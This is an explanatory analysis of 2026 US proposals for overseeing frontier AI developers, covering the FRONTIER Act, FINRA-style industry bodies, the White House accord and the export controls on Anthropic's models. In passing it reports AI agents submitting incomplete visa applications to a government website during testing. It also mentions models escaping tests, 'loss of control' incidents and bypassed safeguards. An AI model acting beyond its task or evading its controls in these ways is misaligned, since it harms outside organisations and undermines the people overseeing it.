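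Two other provisions deal with problems in the state laws. The bill counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt. It would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not, and required the developer to report it within 72 hours. The Under Secretary may also use regulations to raise the thresholds for coverage, but not to lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover it.

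### Who enforces the bill if Washington does not

A President who can dismiss the heads of agencies can also discourage them from enforcing a law. The bill partly addresses this risk by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations, for up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan's office says that with several enforcers "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". Because the President cannot dismiss a state attorney general, this may protect better against political interference than a fixed term for the Under Secretary.

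The states' power to sue is a limited safeguard, however. Once the US Attorney General sues a developer, no state may start its own case over the same violation, and any state case already under way must stop. The state can resume its case only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding resolution on the merits. A federal administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore block state cases by suing the developer itself and settling cheaply. Congress could prevent this by letting a state that objects ask the judge to examine the settlement.

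### Government review

Gottheimer and Lawler favour direct review, in which public officials judge a model. No court would need to ask whether a government agency controls these officials, because they would work for one. A developer could still argue that the agency had exceeded its statute or treated the developer unfairly, but any regulator faces such challenges.

The federal government has already restricted models without a review law. Thomas reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Under a review law, a developer would at least know what the government had to prove and where to appeal.

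Alongside its private verifiers, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, in which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

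The June draft instead let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier considered too dangerous, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the draft. The July version is faster, but it makes the decision depend on one member of the President's cabinet. It also makes these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on this ground, so no other federal official can do so if the Secretary refuses.

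Direct review is strong on legal authority and on independence from industry, at least formally. Its weaknesses are political control and staffing. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring good AI engineers and doubts that Congress will pay civil servants that much. Supporters of licensed verifiers add that reliable tests for many of these dangers do not exist yet, and that competing private firms may develop them sooner than an agency would. Neither argument rules out having officials make the final decision using other people's tests, just as medicines regulators rely mostly on trials they do not run themselves.

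### The FINRA proposals

Thomas first proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argued mainly that competition discourages safety testing, because a company that spends longer on tests releases its models later and loses customers, and antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to delay their releases. A body with compulsory membership and an antitrust exemption could hold every developer to the same rules.

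Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June and called it a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Under Google's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later be required for releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Bessent had helped develop, for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

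The SEC would bring more experience of supervising self-regulatory organisations than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would move CAISI's testing staff out of the standards institute that houses them and build a new supervisor around them inside the Commerce Department.

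### How Thomas would build it

In Thomas's July version, independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes candidates, and each candidate needs a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor can veto a successful candidate. Governors serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them. This process cannot select the first independent governors because no independent governors would be in office to vote, so the statute would name them or set up a special committee.

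In April he had given every member company a seat. He now wants the companies to elect a smaller number of governors, so that no single firm can easily push through rules that hurt its rivals. This is an improvement, though with perhaps a dozen members, two or three large companies could still dominate an election. The double majority keeps out independents whom the industry finds ignorant or hostile, but it may also keep out a well-informed critic.

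The supervisor must approve every new rule. It can also ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response is inadequate. Thomas would confine the supervisor's edits to subjects listed in the statute. The Fifth Circuit struck down the original horseracing Act because the agency could not change the private body's policy choices, so the list would have to cover every subject on which the body can make rules.

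His April plan contained a riskier shortcut, under which minor changes, including updates to tests, would have taken effect immediately and the supervisor could have suspended them afterwards. FINRA's routine rules work this way. But raising the pass mark on a test of an AI model's biological knowledge could keep a finished model off the market, and a court might not consider that minor.

The body and its supervisor would both have power to enforce the rules. The body's examiners would inspect developers throughout a model's life and impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would mostly save its power for heavy fines and suspensions. This gives the body a reason to act, because its members would rather deal with it than with the government. The division of sanctions doesn't settle what happens before a release. Models would have to pass the body's tests before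 anyone could use them, so an examiner could block a release by failing a model, without a formal suspension.

The regulator's funding would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by the statute. The levy would also cover foreign models that run on American servers, and would make the regulator less dependent on any one developer. The regulator would not be fully separate from developers, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell much of that computing power, either build frontier models or have invested heavily in companies that do. But they could not withhold the money, because the levy would be compulsory.

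Foreign companies would have to obey the rules without a vote on them. Thomas calls this normal, since foreign firms list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not write. But the arrangement resembles *Carter Coal*, in which the largest producers set terms for competitors outside their agreement. An American company that builds its product on a Chinese model could complain that its supplier's rivals had written the rules. The best answers to that complaint are the independent majority and the supervisor's approval, provided that the majority is independent in practice and the supervisor actually reviews the rules.

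### A barred release

Suppose a developer submits a model report on 1 May and plans to release the model on 31 May. Examiners find that the report covers the model's answers to questions about dangerous viruses but not what the model can do when connected to laboratory software. The industry body's board declares the report inadequate and bars the release until the developer runs the missing tests.

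Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could make this order. If the developer had committed to those tests in its own framework, the US Attorney General or a participating state could ask a court for an injunction, and a judge might delay the release. If the developer had made no such commitment, the report might be poor but lawful. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the model only on a preliminary determination or finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A gap in a report does not establish that risk, so an order that relied on the gap alone would be *ultra vires*.

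A FINRA-style statute could make the body's approval a condition of release and require it to reject inadequate reports. The effect of a rejection would then depend largely on when the supervisor reviews it.

If the order takes effect before the developer can appeal, it is vulnerable to legal challenge. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning in *Alpine* concerned a penalty that would have closed the firm before the SEC reviewed the merits. A start-up whose only product is the blocked model could make nearly the same argument. Google would find it harder, because it could keep selling its other products during the appeal, although it might lose customers to a competitor. The Sixth Circuit would probably uphold the scheme as a whole, since the supervisor could rewrite the body's rules and reconsider its orders. The Fifth Circuit would ask whether the supervisor could have stopped the order from being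 issued. Concurrent enforcement does not guarantee that power, so the statute should state that the supervisor can halt the body's cases as well as bring its own.

If the board can only recommend a bar, and the supervisor decides before 31 May, the order would probably survive a nondelegation challenge in any of these courts. In its telephone fund decision, the Supreme Court allowed private recommendations that had no effect until an agency adopted them. The developer could still argue that the supervisor's decision was unreasonable, and a judge would then examine the supervisor's reasons.

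Under prior review, the developer might release the model before the supervisor finishes reading. If it publishes the model's weights, no later order can recover them. Congress could solve this with a fixed waiting period for every covered model, as it has for mergers. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. The statute sets that wait, so it doesn't depend on a competitor's decision. Google's 30 days could serve the same purpose, with the last ten set aside for the supervisor.

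The statute would also have to specify what happens if the supervisor does not act on a private body's order barring a release. If inaction counts as approval, the order binds the developer without any official having decided on it, which raises the nondelegation problem again. Letting the release go ahead unless the supervisor approves the order is legally safer, but an understaffed agency might let through a dangerous model. This second rule is preferable if the Commerce Secretary can also issue a short emergency order, as under the FRONTIER Act, because a public official would then be responsible for the urgent cases.

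Even with prior review, the order could fail for other reasons:

- **Rivals on the board.** Every industry governor would probably work for a competitor of the barred company. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that a state board of independent optometrists could not fairly hear charges against optometrists who worked for a chain, since its members might gain the chain's business. Only the independent governors should vote on releases. Thomas counts the members' wish to see their rivals scrutinised as a reason to expect vigorous enforcement, but the same wish makes them unsuitable judges.
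- **An unknown standard.** If no rule had told developers to test models with laboratory software, the company could argue that it had no fair warning. The body would do better to adopt the rule first and apply it to the next model.
- **No chance to answer.** The developer may have run the tests and left them out by mistake. A day or two to reply would prevent some bad orders and make the rest easier to defend.

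An order that avoids these problems may still be a poor decision. Under the telephone fund ruling, a supervisor could probably approve a standard that its staff barely understood. A duty to give written reasons would make that lack of understanding harder to hide.

### The constitutional objection

Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that "the presidency can't be privatized" and that no such body can be lawful, because FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause.

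The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the horseracing authority, and the D.C. Circuit has yet to rule on FINRA. If Morgan is right, Congress could still save the scheme by having the Commerce Secretary appoint the board and the hearing officers. But the President could then probably have the board dismissed, and the scheme would lose the feature Thomas values most. Congress might instead keep the private board and leave every binding decision to the agency. That would weaken Morgan's objection but not remove it, because Morgan also objects to private people conducting examinations.

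He seems to go too far on this last point. Private accountants have examined public companies under federal law since the 1930s, and courts do not treat them as officers of the United States. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act resemble those accountants much more than they resemble FINRA's hearing officers, so a ruling against FINRA would be less of a threat to the bill.

### Frazier and the history of self-regulation

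Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, accepts much of the case for private experts, agreeing that the government lacks expertise and moves too slowly. He adds that an independent evaluator might be more acceptable to other countries than the US government would be. But he argues that supporters of "audited self-regulation" may not fully acknowledge its recurring failures or the constitutional barriers (abstract of *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

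In a Cato Institute essay, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) recalls that after 1934 the stock exchanges were supposed to take the lead in regulation while the SEC kept a shotgun "behind the door", as its chairman William O. Douglas put it. The exchanges fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power over their rules and discipline. Frazier expects an AI body to follow the same path. He predicts that courts and politicians will demand closer supervision, and that each layer of approval will add delay until the body loses the speed that was the reason for creating it.

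AI differs from finance in ways that both help and hurt this argument. An order against one AI developer can affect a far larger investment than the expulsion of a small brokerage, so the pressure for government control will be greater. But the AI body might have a dozen members, compared with the more than 3,000 firms that FINRA oversees. A supervisor that received only a few release orders a year could decide each within days if it had the staff. Congress can therefore avoid much of the delay by requiring prior review only for decisions that keep a model off the market and setting deadlines for that review. Frazier recommends both measures and would also name one court to hear the appeals.

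Frazier's more radical proposal is to divide oversight by type of danger. One private body would test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, another would test for biological risks under the health department, and CAISI would set a common minimum standard. Each supervisor would understand its subject, but a general-purpose model raises all of these risks at once, so its developer might need several approvals and could receive conflicting instructions. It is also unclear which existing agency would supervise tests for loss of control. Frazier also suggests separating testing from punishment, which seems more useful than dividing the work by type of danger.

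### Capture by the industry

Other critics worry less about the Constitution than about industry control of the regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares an industry-funded regulator to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns of "composition drift", in which a board's public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, broadly supports the idea but notes that a body with only a few members is easier to capture. The companies should therefore not decide which developers the rules cover.

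Thomas replies that every regulator faces this risk, and that AI companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot see. He also argues that outsiders can watch a dozen companies more closely than thousands. They can, but with so few companies, most qualified examiners will have worked for one of them or hope to.

A statute can deal with part of this. It can give the supervisor control of the membership threshold, as Thomas proposes, require an independent majority, and bar governors from joining a developer for some years after they leave. It could also follow the Council's suggestion and use only non-industry money to define what counts as safe, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. Thomas's levy would not qualify because the money comes from the industry. No statute can create independent experts quickly, and a long ban on working for developers would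 discourage some of the few who exist.

The Council's article raises a further problem that financial regulation never had. A body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies, and its findings might be dangerous to publish. Congress could require security clearances and secure facilities, but the more of the work became secret, the less the public could check whether the body was doing it honestly.

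### The position after the midterm elections

None of these designs had become law by December 2026. The sponsors of the June draft wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). They developed the FRONTIER Act from that draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

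Bills still pending, including Gottheimer and Lawler's if Congress has not acted on it, have little time left because they lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. That probably helps Trahan, whose revised summary already moves towards a federal floor. Democrats may also be less willing to accept the Commerce Secretary's exclusive power over emergency orders, since they would be leaving it with a member of Trump's cabinet.

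The FINRA model has prominent supporters but is further from becoming law. Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year. A voluntary version could start without Congress, but Thomas considers legislation essential for compulsory membership, binding rules and a lasting exemption from antitrust law. Bloomberg reported in July that the Bessent plan was awaiting a decision by the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the White House adopts the plan, it will need votes from a Democratic Congress to make membership compulsory.

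## The White House accord and oversight without a statute

On 29 September 2026, while the bills were pending in Congress, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of company commitments on controls and audits. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.) The accord shares some of the FRONTIER Act's aims, but no statute supports it. The group of officials that Trump set up five days later has no enforcement powers of its own.

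### The four layers and their dates

According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
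2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and to make sure the company deals with what they find.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", presumably by the company. As in Illinois, a company with lax controls could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. The findings go to the board committee, and the accord gives officials and the public no right to see them.

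The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. The President's signature does not protect the companies from such suits, because only Congress can grant an exemption from antitrust law.

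Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a Reuters report on CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since the companies say only that they "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January.

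### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), leads it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the office that manages the federal workforce. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also makes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth members and lists the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as an outside participant. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, which puts the deadline in February 2027.

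The announcement gave no indication of the Force's authority or oversight duties, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Its leaders have powers in their other jobs. The FTC, for example, can compel a company to produce documents. But that power belongs to the commission under its own statute, and Clayton does not gain it by having Ferguson as his deputy on the Force. If the Force asked OpenAI for its auditor's report, OpenAI could refuse. The FTC could then demand the report for its own investigation, and if OpenAI still refused, a court would decide whether the demand was lawful.

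Clayton described the government's role in stronger terms in October, when he said Americans want it to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He was discussing an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents, during testing, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. He cited no law that required Anthropic to obey, though few companies would want to defy such an instruction.

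The visa incident is one reason the Force is considering mandatory incident reports. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force was already telling laboratories to report incidents in mid-October, and that it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force can recommend a legal duty, but creating one would require a statute.

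### The order that disclaims licensing

The administration had already ruled out compulsory approval of new models. On 2 June, two months after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its skill at finding security flaws, Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The framework applies to models that reach a threshold on a classified test of hacking ability.

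The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for language against licensing. Trump probably conceded very little legally by including the clause, because he could not have created a licensing system without statutory authority, as an article on the legal site Just Security points out.

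The order also leaves the government plenty of informal influence. Officials can help choose the partners who receive a model early, and the order contains no criteria for that choice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### What could still bind the companies

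The accord contains no penalty, though Trump has called it "morally binding". If one of the six companies had no auditor by January, it could simply admit that it had missed the date. It would face greater legal risk if it said something false.

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. Broadly, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter that affects their choices. It has used this power to police voluntary schemes, including against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a programme for transferring personal data from Europe. A signatory that advertised an independent audit when its auditor had seen only a slide presentation would risk similar action. A claim to have "robust" controls would be harder to challenge because the word is vague.

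The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. Whether the FTC would sue a signatory of the accord is also uncertain, because the President can now dismiss its commissioners at will and its chairman helps run the Force. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws. California's attorney general has another option, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a company wrote the accord's audits into its framework, he could sue it for skipping one, at least until the company amended the framework.

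Securities law, which protects investors, already matters to Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, whose shares trade publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in July but were considering listing their shares, according to Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook. Investors can sue over a false statement of fact if it was important, the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and it caused them a loss. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading statements. A company that has never discussed its audits might therefore be free to keep quiet about a bad one, but a company that boasts of a clean audit while concealing a failed one would risk liability.

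The SEC could try to make companies disclose their audit results. Trump has announced a smaller change, that the SEC will soon make "super intelligence" a mandatory term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that SEC staff could apply pressure through guidance and questions about companies' filings, but a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking. The same would be true of a duty to publish audits.

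The accord is probably not a contract, since its terms are vague and the government promised little or nothing in return. Ordinary commercial contracts could be more useful. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to have an annual audit, and cancel if it did not. But normally only the parties can enforce such a term, so it would not help a member of the public harmed by the model.

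Directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who in bad faith fail to set up a system for monitoring the company's central legal risks, or who ignore the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the plaintiff alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Such claims rarely succeed, but the accord might slightly improve their chances, because a committee that has read an auditor's warning cannot claim it was unaware of the problem. However, missing an audit is not illegal under federal law, and a court might see it as merely a poor business decision.

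Kupor has said that the Force will coordinate enforcement of existing criminal and civil law by the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC. According to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*, legal experts doubt that this will work well, because the anti-hacking and product liability laws were not written with AI models in mind. For instance, the main federal hacking offence generally requires intentional access without authorisation, and a developer whose model escapes from a test may not have intended any such access. The Justice Department's own task force may indirectly strengthen the accord. The National Law Review reports that this task force will write guidance on how to evaluate compliance measures. Prosecutors might be more lenient with a company whose audits were genuine.

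### The export controls on Anthropic

In June the administration used its power over exports to restrict two models without any AI statute. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It said the government was worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

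Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export needs a licence. The department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Applying one to all foreign users of a commercial AI model was unprecedented.

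*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that Commerce had this power. One regulation the letter cited covers military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, and the letter did not explain which military uses the models served. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules apply only to a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who asks a model a question and reads the answer never sees its code or weights. Commerce could reply that a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

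A court that reached this question would interpret "release" for itself, as *Loper Bright* requires, but a company would have difficulty getting a court to reach it. The export control statute exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot make the usual argument that the agency acted arbitrarily. It would have to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers, which courts rarely find in such cases, or had violated the Constitution, for example by punishing the company for its speech. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Commerce gave no public explanation that might have addressed their suspicion.

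Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models' outputs are informational materials, which some trade laws protect. A week later Commerce withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Judges often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so an agency can use a doubtful power for a few weeks, get the changes it wants and avoid a judgment. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

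Some critics thought the episode showed that the June order's framework was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and noted that OpenAI also appeared to be limiting access to its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. That description was fair in June, since a company that has just watched a rival lose its best product will hesitate to refuse a test. But export controls would be a poor way to enforce the accord, because Commerce would struggle to explain how a missed audit relates to foreign access to a model.

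### Who is independent of whom

Under the accord, the company controls every layer of oversight. It appoints the auditor and the committee, and it presumably pays the auditor, which gives the auditor the same incentive to please the client as under California's voluntary scheme. The accord calls both "independent" without defining the word. Federal law is stricter about financial audits. A listed company's audit committee, not its managers, must hire the auditor, and committee members may not take consulting fees from the company. The six companies could adopt similar rules for safety audits, but nothing obliges them to. Even if they did, the committee's members would depend on whoever elects the board. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and could replace any director who pressed him too hard.

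The companies do not appoint or pay the Force, although some of the people involved have ties to the technology industry. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber. Their careers do not prove a conflict of interest, and the government needs people who understand the business. The Force is not independent of the President, who chose its leaders, receives its report, and has told it to keep America ahead in the technology whose risks it is studying.

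Kupor has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Officials could then check the auditors' work from outside the company, but they would need the companies' consent or a statute to see the evidence.

### The case for starting with promises

The administration argues that regulation could do more harm than the risks it addresses. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the government should partner with innovators and not "stifle them". Kupor adds that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries. Michael said in November that the Force would publish the laws and regulations that already apply to AI laboratories. He wanted to give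 Americans confidence in the companies, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could "kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

A trial period also makes practical sense because nobody has settled how to audit a frontier model, and Congress could learn from a year of voluntary audits before it makes any method compulsory. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. But Congress will learn little if the companies keep the audit results to themselves.

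Critics answer that nobody can enforce these promises. Before the accord, Representative Lori Trahan said that no federal agency had clear authority to intervene when something went wrong, and that the companies should not be "operating on the honor system". The blogger Zvi quoted her remarks in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Trahan later criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would amount to more than public relations.

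The critics overstate their case only slightly. The FTC, a state or an investor can sue a company that lies about its audit, but no federal authority can make the company have an audit, publish the result or act on it. Past experience also partly supports the critics. In 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from many of the same companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which were behind the hacking incidents of 2026. The commitments did not prevent those incidents, though the incidents might have been worse without them.
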